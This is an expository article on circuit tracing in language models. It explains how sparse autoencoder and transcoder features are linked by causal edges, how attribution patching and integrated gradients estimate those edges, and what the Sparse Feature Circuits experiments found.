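# Causal edges between features in circuit tracing: how one feature activates another across a language model's layers

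## Layers, features and what an edge between features means

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A researcher takes one prompt, lists the features that are active while the model processes it, and draws a graph whose edges measure how much one feature contributed to another. A feature is a learned unit that ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as a person's name or a passage of French text. The meaning of an edge depends on how information gets from one layer to a later one.

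### The forward pass as a running sum

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP, a small neural network that works on one position at a time. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. One run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

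Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this additive structure. At any depth the residual stream is just the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k<\ell}\Big(\sum_{h}\text{head}_{k,h} + \text{mlp}_k\Big)$$

The stream does no processing of its own. Reading from it means applying a linear map to the vector, after a normalization step rescales it, and writing means adding a vector to it. The heads of an attention layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. They move information from one token position to another, which the MLPs cannot do.

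Edges can skip layers because whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes a vector that cancels it. Layer 3 can therefore affect layer 20 even if the layers between them don't use what it wrote. Cancellation does seem to happen. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may be a sign that they delete what they read.

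### Why single neurons make poor nodes

Neurons, the units in the hidden layer of an MLP, make poor nodes for a graph of the computation because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An edge from that neuron to a later one would be close to useless, because nobody could tell which of the four was responsible for the effect.

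The leading explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. If each concept is rare, a network can give each one its own direction, and they will only occasionally interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important features when all of them were always active, but it represented more than two, with some interference, when the features were sparse (rarely active).

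*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two on/off features. Keeping only the positive part of $h$ recovers $f_1$, and keeping only the positive part of $-h$ recovers $f_2$. This fails only when both features are on, which happens for one input in ten thousand if each is independently on 1% of the time.

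Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

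### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of active units. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder and decoder are

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

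where the number of features is much larger than the dimension of $x$. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), the direction it reads from, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), the direction it writes to. The raw score $\pi_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ is its preactivation. Written out, the original vector becomes

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

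Almost all the $a_i$ are zero on any given token. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the active features don't account for.

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active. Three rules are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive preactivation: $a_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$.
- JumpReLU keeps $\pi_i$ unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold $\theta_i$, and otherwise sets the feature to zero.
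- TopK keeps the $k$ largest preactivations and sets all others to zero.

ReLU dictionaries need a training penalty on the size of the activations to make them sparse, but that penalty also shrinks activations that should stay unchanged. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a separate threshold for each feature and penalizing only the number of active features. TopK needs no penalty because the number of active features is fixed in advance. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a TopK variant that selects active features across a batch of tokens, as the state of the art. After training, a BatchTopK dictionary becomes a JumpReLU dictionary with a single threshold for all features.

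The choice of rule also affects what an edge can explain. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activity depends only on its own preactivation, so the inputs to that preactivation fully determine the activity. Under TopK, a feature can become inactive because another feature's preactivation rises above its own, even if its own inputs don't change.

The reconstruction error matters more than it may appear to. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from this substitution with the damage from zeroing the residual stream. A graph without the error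 would omit much of the computation, which is why *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies the error itself.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself works with these features. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Four relations between two features

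Suppose a researcher fits a dictionary at every layer and runs a prompt. The result is a list of active features, layer by layer. From it one can read off what the model represents at each depth, but not how any of it came about. Take an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, both active. They could stand in any of these relations:

- Similar direction: their decoder vectors point nearly the same way. This is common, because directions persist in the residual stream and dictionaries at different layers learn them again. Researchers use it to match features across layers.
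- Co-activation: they tend to be active on the same tokens.
- Direct effect: part of what $s$ writes reaches the encoder vector of $t$ without passing through any other feature.
- Total effect: the direct effect plus everything that reaches $t$ because $s$ changed other features along the way.

Similarity and co-activation are easy to measure, but they don't show that one feature activates another. Suppose a model has a feature for Japan at layer 4 and a feature for capital cities at layer 8. Both encoder vectors pick up the embedding of the token "Tokyo", so both features are active whenever the word appears. Suppose also that the Japan feature's decoder vector is perpendicular to the capital feature's encoder vector, and that no other path connects the two features. Setting the Japan feature to zero then leaves the capital feature's activation unchanged. The features are strongly correlated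 because they both respond to the token's embedding, and neither affects the other.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model completing a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays. One group of features concerned sport and another concerned Jordan. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group, so the two worked mostly in parallel.

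Direct and total effects can differ even in sign. Let $s$ have activation 2 and feed $t$ with weight 0.5. Let $s$ also drive an intermediate feature $m$ with weight 1, so that $m$ has activation 2 as well, and let $m$ inhibit $t$ with weight −0.75. If other inputs supply 3, the preactivation of $t$ is

$$3 + 0.5 \cdot 2 - 0.75 \cdot 2 = 2.5$$

Setting $s$ to zero while holding $m$ at 2 lowers the preactivation of $t$ from 2.5 to 1.5, so the direct effect of $s$ is +1. If $m$ is allowed to respond, it also falls to zero and the preactivation rises to 3, so the total effect of $s$ is −0.5. Saying that $s$ "activates" $t$ is therefore ambiguous unless the type of effect is specified.

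Edges in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues represent direct effects, which travel either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry the information to another position. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges. Edges between SAE features are more complicated because the route from one dictionary to the next may run through an MLP, whose response is nonlinear. Transcoders avoid this problem because they are dictionaries whose features stand in for the MLP's computation.

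### What makes an edge causal

A causal edge is a claim about what would change if the earlier activation had a different value during the same forward pass, with the prompt and the model's weights held fixed. To test it, a researcher replaces $a_s$ with some value $v$, which amounts to adding $(v - a_s)\,d_s$ to the residual stream at that position, then runs the rest of the pass and records the effect on $t$. Testing every pair of features this way takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient, a method called attribution patching.

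To complete the claim, we must also specify the value $v$. Zero is a natural choice, but Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original activation. We must also specify which parts of the model can respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their original values, which excludes any influence through where the heads attend. Finally, we must specify whether we measure the preactivation of $t$ or its activation. In the example above, if $t$ follows the JumpReLU rule with threshold 2, the direct intervention lowers its preactivation from 2.5 to 1.5, but its activation falls from 2.5 to 0.

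Shi and colleagues stress the same gap. The usual formula for a direct contribution assumes that the later feature is already active and ignores its threshold, so it does not show that the earlier feature made the later one fire. They rank claims about features on six levels, from information that some decoder can extract from an activation to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Causal edges belong in the upper part of that scale, so finding two features active together is not enough to establish one.

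### One prompt or all prompts

An edge can also hold on one prompt without holding in general. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by a weight. The activation varies with the prompt, and so does part of the weight, because it includes routes through attention, and attention patterns change with the text. Only the connection along the residual stream stays constant, because it depends solely on how closely the decoder vector of $s$ lines up with the encoder vector of $t$.

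The model's general wiring is hard to read off these constant connections because, with millions of features writing to one stream, nearly every pair has one. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which never activate together can still have large weights between them, an effect of interference that never influences the model's behaviour on real text. Co-activation can therefore show whether a connection ever carries a signal, although it cannot show that one feature acts on another.

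### From circuits of neurons to circuits of features

Researchers first traced circuits in vision models, between neurons that appeared to stand for visual concepts. In a plain network, the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the weight that connects them. For language models, Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and acknowledged much less success with MLPs. Bricken and colleagues then offered dictionary features as a replacement for MLP neurons, but in a one-layer model, which has no later MLP for a feature to act on.

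Work on deeper models has since gone in two directions. Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs from transcoders, while Marks and colleagues kept SAEs and estimated the effect of intervening on each feature. Shi and colleagues report that, in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, circuits of about 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This is a strong argument for using features as nodes, but the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and reproduced much less of the behaviour, with a faithfulness score of 0.21. Removing the reconstruction errors of the residual-stream dictionaries also severely disrupted the model.

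## Edges between SAE features from interventions and gradients

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a way to draw edges between SAE features without testing every pair. Their method estimates how much the model's output would change if one feature's activation changed, and how much of that change passes through each later feature. They first applied it to Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The 2025 conference version added Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, and revised the formula for an edge.

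### Splicing the dictionaries into the model

The method needs an SAE wherever a feature could be a node. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings, on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, and on the residual stream after each block. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

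During the forward pass, they replace each of these vectors with its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. This sum equals the original vector, so the model's output doesn't change, but the activations $a_i$ and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ are now separate variables that a researcher can overwrite or differentiate with respect to. Each feature and each error vector at each token position becomes a node. An error node is much coarser than a feature node because it holds a whole vector instead of a single number.

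Keeping the errors as nodes lets the graph account for the model's actual output. In Pythia-70M, the dictionaries left between 1% and 17% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

Software computes the error as $x$ minus the reconstruction. If it also differentiates through that subtraction, any increase in $a_i$ raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount, so every feature appears to have no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant (a stop-gradient) when they differentiate with respect to a feature. For nodes earlier in the model, they compute the gradient as if the dictionary weren't there.

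### How much a node affects the output

The next ingredient is a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. Take the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers". A suitable metric is

$$y = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

which equals the difference between the two logits, because the normalizing term cancels. The indirect effect of a node is the change in $y$ when a researcher runs the clean input but overwrites that node with its value from the patch input, letting everything after it respond:

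$$\text{IE}(s) = y\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a_s = a_s^{\text{patch}})\big) - y(x_{\text{clean}})$$

If there is no natural second input, the researcher sets the node to zero instead.

Computing each indirect effect exactly takes a forward pass, and there are many nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests how consistent and specific circuits are, found between 10,700 and 31,100 SAE features per example whose activations differed between the clean and altered inputs. Even 10,700 features form about 57 million pairs, although not all of them could have an edge.

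Attribution patching avoids these runs by assuming that the metric responds in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(s) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} \big(a_s^{\text{patch}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives, so the estimate covers every node at once.

Attribution patching gives a poor estimate when the metric is nonlinear in the patched activation. Suppose the metric is $y = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch raises $a$ from 0 to 4. The true effect is 3, but the slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients removes most of this error by averaging the slope at several points between the clean value and the patch value. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, eight lie above 1 and have slope 1, so the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate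 is $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects, using 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, so they used it for their main experiments. It takes more compute because nodes that affect one another need separate passes, so the extra compute grows with both the number of interpolation points and the depth of the model.

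### The weight of an edge

An edge from an upstream feature $s$ to a downstream feature $t$ should measure how a change in $s$ affects the metric through its direct effect on $t$. Marks and colleagues define it with an intervention in two steps:

1. Set $s$ to its patch value, hold every node between $s$ and $t$ at its clean value, and record the value that $t$ takes.
2. Run the clean input again, set $t$ to the recorded value, and measure the change in $y$.

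Each step has a linear estimate. In step 1, $t$ changes by roughly the change in $s$ times the direct derivative of $a_t$ with respect to $a_s$. In step 2, the metric changes by roughly that amount times the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a_t$. Together they give a product of three terms:

$$w_{s \to t} = \big(a_s^{\text{patch}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_t}$$

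The derivative of $y$ makes the edge weight specific to one metric. If $s$ strongly activates $t$ but $t$ doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are", the weight is zero. To find only whether $s$ activates $t$, one can leave out that derivative and use the product of the other two terms.

Separating direct from indirect influence takes more work. Between residual-stream features in adjacent layers, influence can also run through the attention layer and the MLP in between, which have nodes of their own. The 2024 version of the method computes the full derivative and subtracts the part that runs through each intermediate node $k$:

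$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} - \sum_k \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_s}$$

In the example from the previous section, $s$ feeds $t$ with weight 0.5. It also feeds an intermediate feature $m$ with weight 1, and $m$ inhibits $t$ with weight −0.75. The full derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ is $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. Subtracting the −0.75 that comes through $m$ leaves the direct weight, 0.5. If each unit of $t$ adds 0.4 to the metric and a researcher lowers $s$ from 2 to 0, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is $-2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.4 = -0.4$, and the edge from $s$ to $m$ is $-2 \cdot 1 \cdot (-0.75 \cdot 0.4) = 0.6$. The two edges add up to 0.2, the total effect of the ablation on the metric.

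This subtraction is correct only if the intermediate nodes don't feed each other. That holds in Pythia, where the attention layer and the MLP of a block run in parallel. In Gemma 2, the MLP's input includes the output of the attention layer in the same block, so the sum double-counts the route from $s$ through attention and then the MLP to $t$. The 2025 formula avoids this by holding all intermediate nodes constant while differentiating, which matches step 1 of the definition.

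The same formula applies to error nodes, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. Computing the full matrix for an error node would take one backward pass per dimension. Marks and colleagues instead multiply by the metric's gradient first, which reduces the target to a single number, so they need only one further pass.

### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues first discard every node whose estimated effect is smaller in size than a node threshold, then filter edges the same way with an edge threshold. They use thresholds of 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges in their circuits for agreement across a clause or phrase, and 0.4 and 0.04 in a circuit that continues number sequences. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on how many nodes a person is willing to label, and an edge may be missing only because its effect is weak.

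The scores are also averages over inputs. When all the sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat a feature at different positions as separate nodes. On ordinary text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions before averaging, so each feature is one node. In both cases, a connection that has positive effects on some inputs and negative effects on others can score near zero.

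### The subject-verb agreement experiments

The main test was subject-verb agreement, in four forms:

- Simple agreement: "The parents", followed by "is" or "are".
- Agreement inside a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like" or "likes".
- Agreement across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "do" or "does".
- Agreement across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "has" or "have".

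Each clean sentence has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

To evaluate a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

Here $y(M)$ is the average metric for the full model and $y(\varnothing)$ is the average when every node is set to its mean value. The ideal score is 1. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, and its ideal score is 0, which would mean nothing relevant is left there. Both scores are computed on held-out sentences. They cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test set.

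This test produced the Pythia-70M comparison of roughly 100 features with 1,500 neurons. The gap was wider in Gemma-2-2B, where about 500 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 50,000 neurons to account for half. Removing a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminated the models' performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

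Features were also easier to interpret than neurons. Human raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100, giving an average of 32.6 to random neurons, 52.8 to random features, and 62.3 to the 30 most influential features for agreement across a relative clause. Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from a chat group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a broader sample might have given different scores.

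Both measures test only the nodes, because the evaluation leaves all connections between the remaining nodes intact, including those below the edge threshold. A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit contains the right features, but the score would be the same if every edge weight in the circuit diagram were wrong.

Marks and colleagues then labelled two small circuits by hand for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, one in Pythia with 86 nodes and one in Gemma with 223. In both, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Other features detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number.

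This algorithm is plausible. In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85% of their features, which suggests that the mechanism is general. But both labelled circuits reproduce only about a fifth of the models' performance, and the rest comes from unlabelled nodes.

### Using a circuit to change a model

In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data, the Pythia-based classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

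Marks and colleagues computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. With Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features also eliminated most of the dependence on gender, but accuracy was only 76.0% until they retrained the final classification layer, which raised it to 95.0%.

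This is good evidence that the method finds features that matter and that people can label them well enough to decide which to remove. It provides little evidence about the edges, since the procedure never uses them.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in ordinary text. In one cluster, Pythia continues numbered lists such as "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". The circuit contains features that recognize a repeated pattern and copy the "3", and features that turn a number into its successor. An edge connects these two groups of features, and the model predicts "4". The explanation does depend on the edges here, but Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these automatically found circuits as an open problem.

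### What happens without the error nodes

The errors of the residual stream matter most. When Marks and colleagues left them out, performance stayed low no matter how many features they included. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, which later studied agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, also found that ablating the residual error nodes destroyed performance.

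A likely reason is that everything a later layer receives passes through the residual stream, whereas an MLP or attention dictionary covers only one update to it. The dictionaries' reconstruction errors are consistent with this. When Marks and colleagues replaced a single residual-stream vector in Pythia with its reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and at most 0.05 for attention outputs.

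The circuit therefore depends on its error nodes, but they don't explain what it does. An edge between a feature and an error node shows that the feature affects something outside the dictionary or is affected by it, depending on the edge's direction, but doesn't identify the concept involved. Error nodes also make circuit sizes hard to compare, because one error node can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot their results without error nodes.

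### Why an edge through an MLP depends on the prompt

For residual stream features $s$ and $t$ in adjacent layers, the direct derivative is $e_t \cdot d_s$ whenever $t$ is active, which is the constant connection described in the previous section.

An edge into an MLP's output has no such constant. Let $s$ be a feature of the residual stream before the MLP and $t$ a feature of the MLP's output. Neuron $n$ reads the stream with weights $u_n$, has preactivation $z_n$ and writes with weights $v_n$, and $\phi$ is the neurons' activation function. Leaving out normalization, the derivative while $t$ is active is

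$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} = \sum_n (e_t \cdot v_n)\;\phi'(z_n)\;(u_n \cdot d_s)$$

The products $e_t \cdot v_n$ and $u_n \cdot d_s$ are fixed after training, but the slope $\phi'(z_n)$ varies because $z_n$ depends on everything in the residual stream at that position. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so whether the neuron passes on the influence of $s$ depends on the other features active on the prompt.

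Suppose $s$ feeds two ReLU neurons with weight 1 each, and one neuron excites $t$ with weight 1 while the other inhibits it with weight −1. The derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ is +1 on a prompt that turns on only the excitatory neuron, −1 on a prompt that turns on only the inhibitory neuron, and 0 on a prompt that turns on both. The model's weights and the two features are the same each time, but an observer would conclude that $s$ activates $t$, inhibits it or has no effect on it, depending on the prompt.

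Averaging doesn't solve this, since the average over the first two prompts would be zero and the edge would disappear. Such cancellation is less of a concern for sentences built from one template, where the MLP is probably in a similar state each time, than for varied text. Even on a single prompt, the derivative is accurate only for changes small enough to leave the neurons' slopes roughly unchanged. Setting a feature to zero may switch neurons on or off, and the edge then gives the wrong prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows both the nodes and the edges of a circuit to depend on the input. Transcoders avoid this particular problem.

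### Where gradients mislead

A gradient measures how the model responds to a very small change, while an intervention usually makes a large one. Their results disagree most where the response is flat at the starting point.

In one such case, the method misses a connection through which one feature activates another. Suppose $t$ is inactive on the clean input and patching $s$ would switch it on. Below its threshold, $t$ doesn't respond to small changes, so the derivative of $a_t$ is zero and the formula assigns no edge. Swapping the clean and patch inputs may recover the edge, since $t$ is then active at the starting point.

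The softmax in attention, which turns a head's scores into weights that sum to 1, creates another flat region. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the score of one exceeds the other's by 5. That token receives a weight of 0.993, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score gap is 0.0066. If a patch changes the gap to −5, the weight falls by 0.987 to 0.007, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.066, about one fifteenth of the true value. Averaging the slope over ten points, as integrated gradients does, predicts a drop of 0.986. One can also calculate the new attention weights exactly, which takes little compute, and use a gradient only for the rest of the model.

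Integrated gradients has its own drawbacks. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that it is noisy on deep models and expensive to compute accurately. They use relevance patching (RelP) instead, which changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear parts of the model:

- For normalization, it treats the number that the layer divides by as a constant.
- For the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, it treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
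- For attention, it treats the attention weights as constants.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, it halves the gradient to each.

The halving prevents double counting. If signals of 2 and 3 multiply to give 6, then each signal times its gradient is also 6, for a total of 12. Halving brings the total back to 6.

*RelP* (2025) leaves the forward pass unchanged and needs only one backward pass. Its circuits, built from the Pythia-70M features of Marks and colleagues, were about as faithful as circuits from ten-step integrated gradients and took a fraction of the compute. RelP avoids the problem with softmax only by leaving out any influence on where the heads attend, as the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also do. A researcher who suspects that this influence matters has to measure it separately.

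Better derivatives don't help when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Removing one alone changes nothing, and both may fall below the node threshold. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in methods that remove parts of a model's input one at a time.

### Later methods and a stronger neuron baseline

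The most important challenge to the original results is to their comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, including the output of an MLP. Arora and colleagues argue that the natural unit is the activation inside the MLP, right after the nonlinearity and before the output weights mix the neurons. Circuits of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs on the same agreement benchmark in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

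With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features still needed somewhat fewer nodes than circuits of neurons. RelP eliminated that difference, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Using neurons requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. At least on this task, the result undercuts the claim that small circuits require features. It doesn't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as features, since a small circuit of polysemantic neurons can still be hard to read.

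Other researchers have changed how nodes are selected. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that intervention-based methods take too much computation with large dictionaries, and fits sparse regressions to SAE features instead. But a regression can link features that are correlated even if neither affects the other. In the Tokyo example of the previous section, a regression that omits the token's embedding could link the Japan feature to the capital-city feature. Edges found this way still need interventions to confirm them.

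*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces individual scores with a learned mask. An optimizer searches for a small set of features that preserves the model's performance when everything else is off. Because it evaluates the features together, it can keep one of two interchangeable features where individual scores might discard both. On tasks that included subject-verb agreement and spotting errors in dictionary keys in code, the resulting circuits were smaller than those of earlier methods and recovered more of the logit difference. The researchers also used their understanding of the circuits to design inputs that made the full model fail in predictable ways. This is a harder test than faithfulness because it involves predicting how the original model will fail.

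## Transcoders, which make the effect of one feature on another linear

An edge between SAE features on either side of an MLP varies with the prompt because it depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoid this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by training a wider network to imitate the MLP and using that network's hidden units as features.

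### From the MLP's input to its output

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the sum of the activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

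A transcoder feature's encoder vector reads the residual stream just before the MLP, and its decoder vector writes to the stream just after the MLP. Because each feature spans the MLP's nonlinearity, the direct path from one transcoder's features to a later transcoder's features contains no neurons.

Take a feature $s$ in the transcoder at one layer and a feature $t$ in the transcoder at a later layer, both at the same token position. The preactivation of $t$ is $e_t \cdot x + b_t$, where $x$ is the residual stream at the later layer. One of the vectors that add up to $x$ is the output of the earlier MLP, which equals the transcoder's prediction plus an error:

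$$\text{MLP} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

The inner product of this sum with $e_t$ has one term for each feature. The term for $s$ is

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt. The inner product doesn't, because both vectors stay fixed once training ends. Dunefsky and colleagues call the two factors input-dependent and input-invariant. Ameisen and colleagues call the second a virtual weight: no matrix in the model contains it, but it acts like a weight between the two features. (The derivation leaves out normalization, whose scaling factor they hold at its value on the prompt, as they do the attention patterns.)

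The formula gives the exact contribution of $s$ to the preactivation of $t$, and to its activation as long as $t$ is active.

In the two-neuron example from the previous section, $s$ fed an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron, and its edge to $t$ was +1, −1 or 0 depending on the prompt. Suppose a transcoder learns one feature for each neuron, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The weights from $s$ to both features are always 1, and the weights from $m_1$ and $m_2$ to $t$ are always 1 and −1. The nonlinearity now affects which nodes appear in the graph for a given prompt, but not the weights between them. If only $m_1$ is active, the graph contains just the excitatory path. If both are active, it contains both paths, and a reader can see that they cancel.

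### Why replace one nonlinear network with another?

At about the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed the same method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They also answered the objection that a transcoder has much the same structure as an MLP, two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so its nonlinearity should be as much of an obstacle as the MLP's.

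Neurons in a plain MLP also have constant weights between them. A neuron with output weights $v_n$ contributes its activation times $v_n \cdot u_m$ to the input of a later neuron with input weights $u_m$. Linear edges alone therefore don't justify training a transcoder. The reason Ge and colleagues give is sparsity, which makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable.

They call the constancy of the weights "edge invariance" and expect that if the main contributor to a feature is active on a different prompt, the feature will probably be active there too, unless new inhibitory inputs appear.

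Their experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, with SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. With attention patterns fixed, every edge in the resulting graph is linear. They prove that the activation of a target feature equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting nodes, and that this also holds after removing nodes. One forward pass and one backward pass are therefore enough to find a circuit and measure how much of the target it explains. This avoids ablation, which can mislead when other parts of the model compensate for the removed part.

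Hierarchical Attribution chooses nodes during the backward pass. When a node's score falls below a threshold, the gradient stops there, so earlier nodes get no credit for paths through nodes left out of the circuit. Ge and colleagues tested it on 20 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the output score than discarding weak nodes after the backward pass.

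In a smaller example, one feature is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket contributed 104% of that feature's activation at the token "1" and 314% at "3". Contributions can exceed 100% because other edges can be negative. At "3", the inner bracket has closed, so a feature for the closing bracket subtracts from the total.

Ge and colleagues remove all reconstruction errors before selecting nodes because the errors can't be interpreted, although they acknowledge that the errors help the model's performance. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors as nodes.

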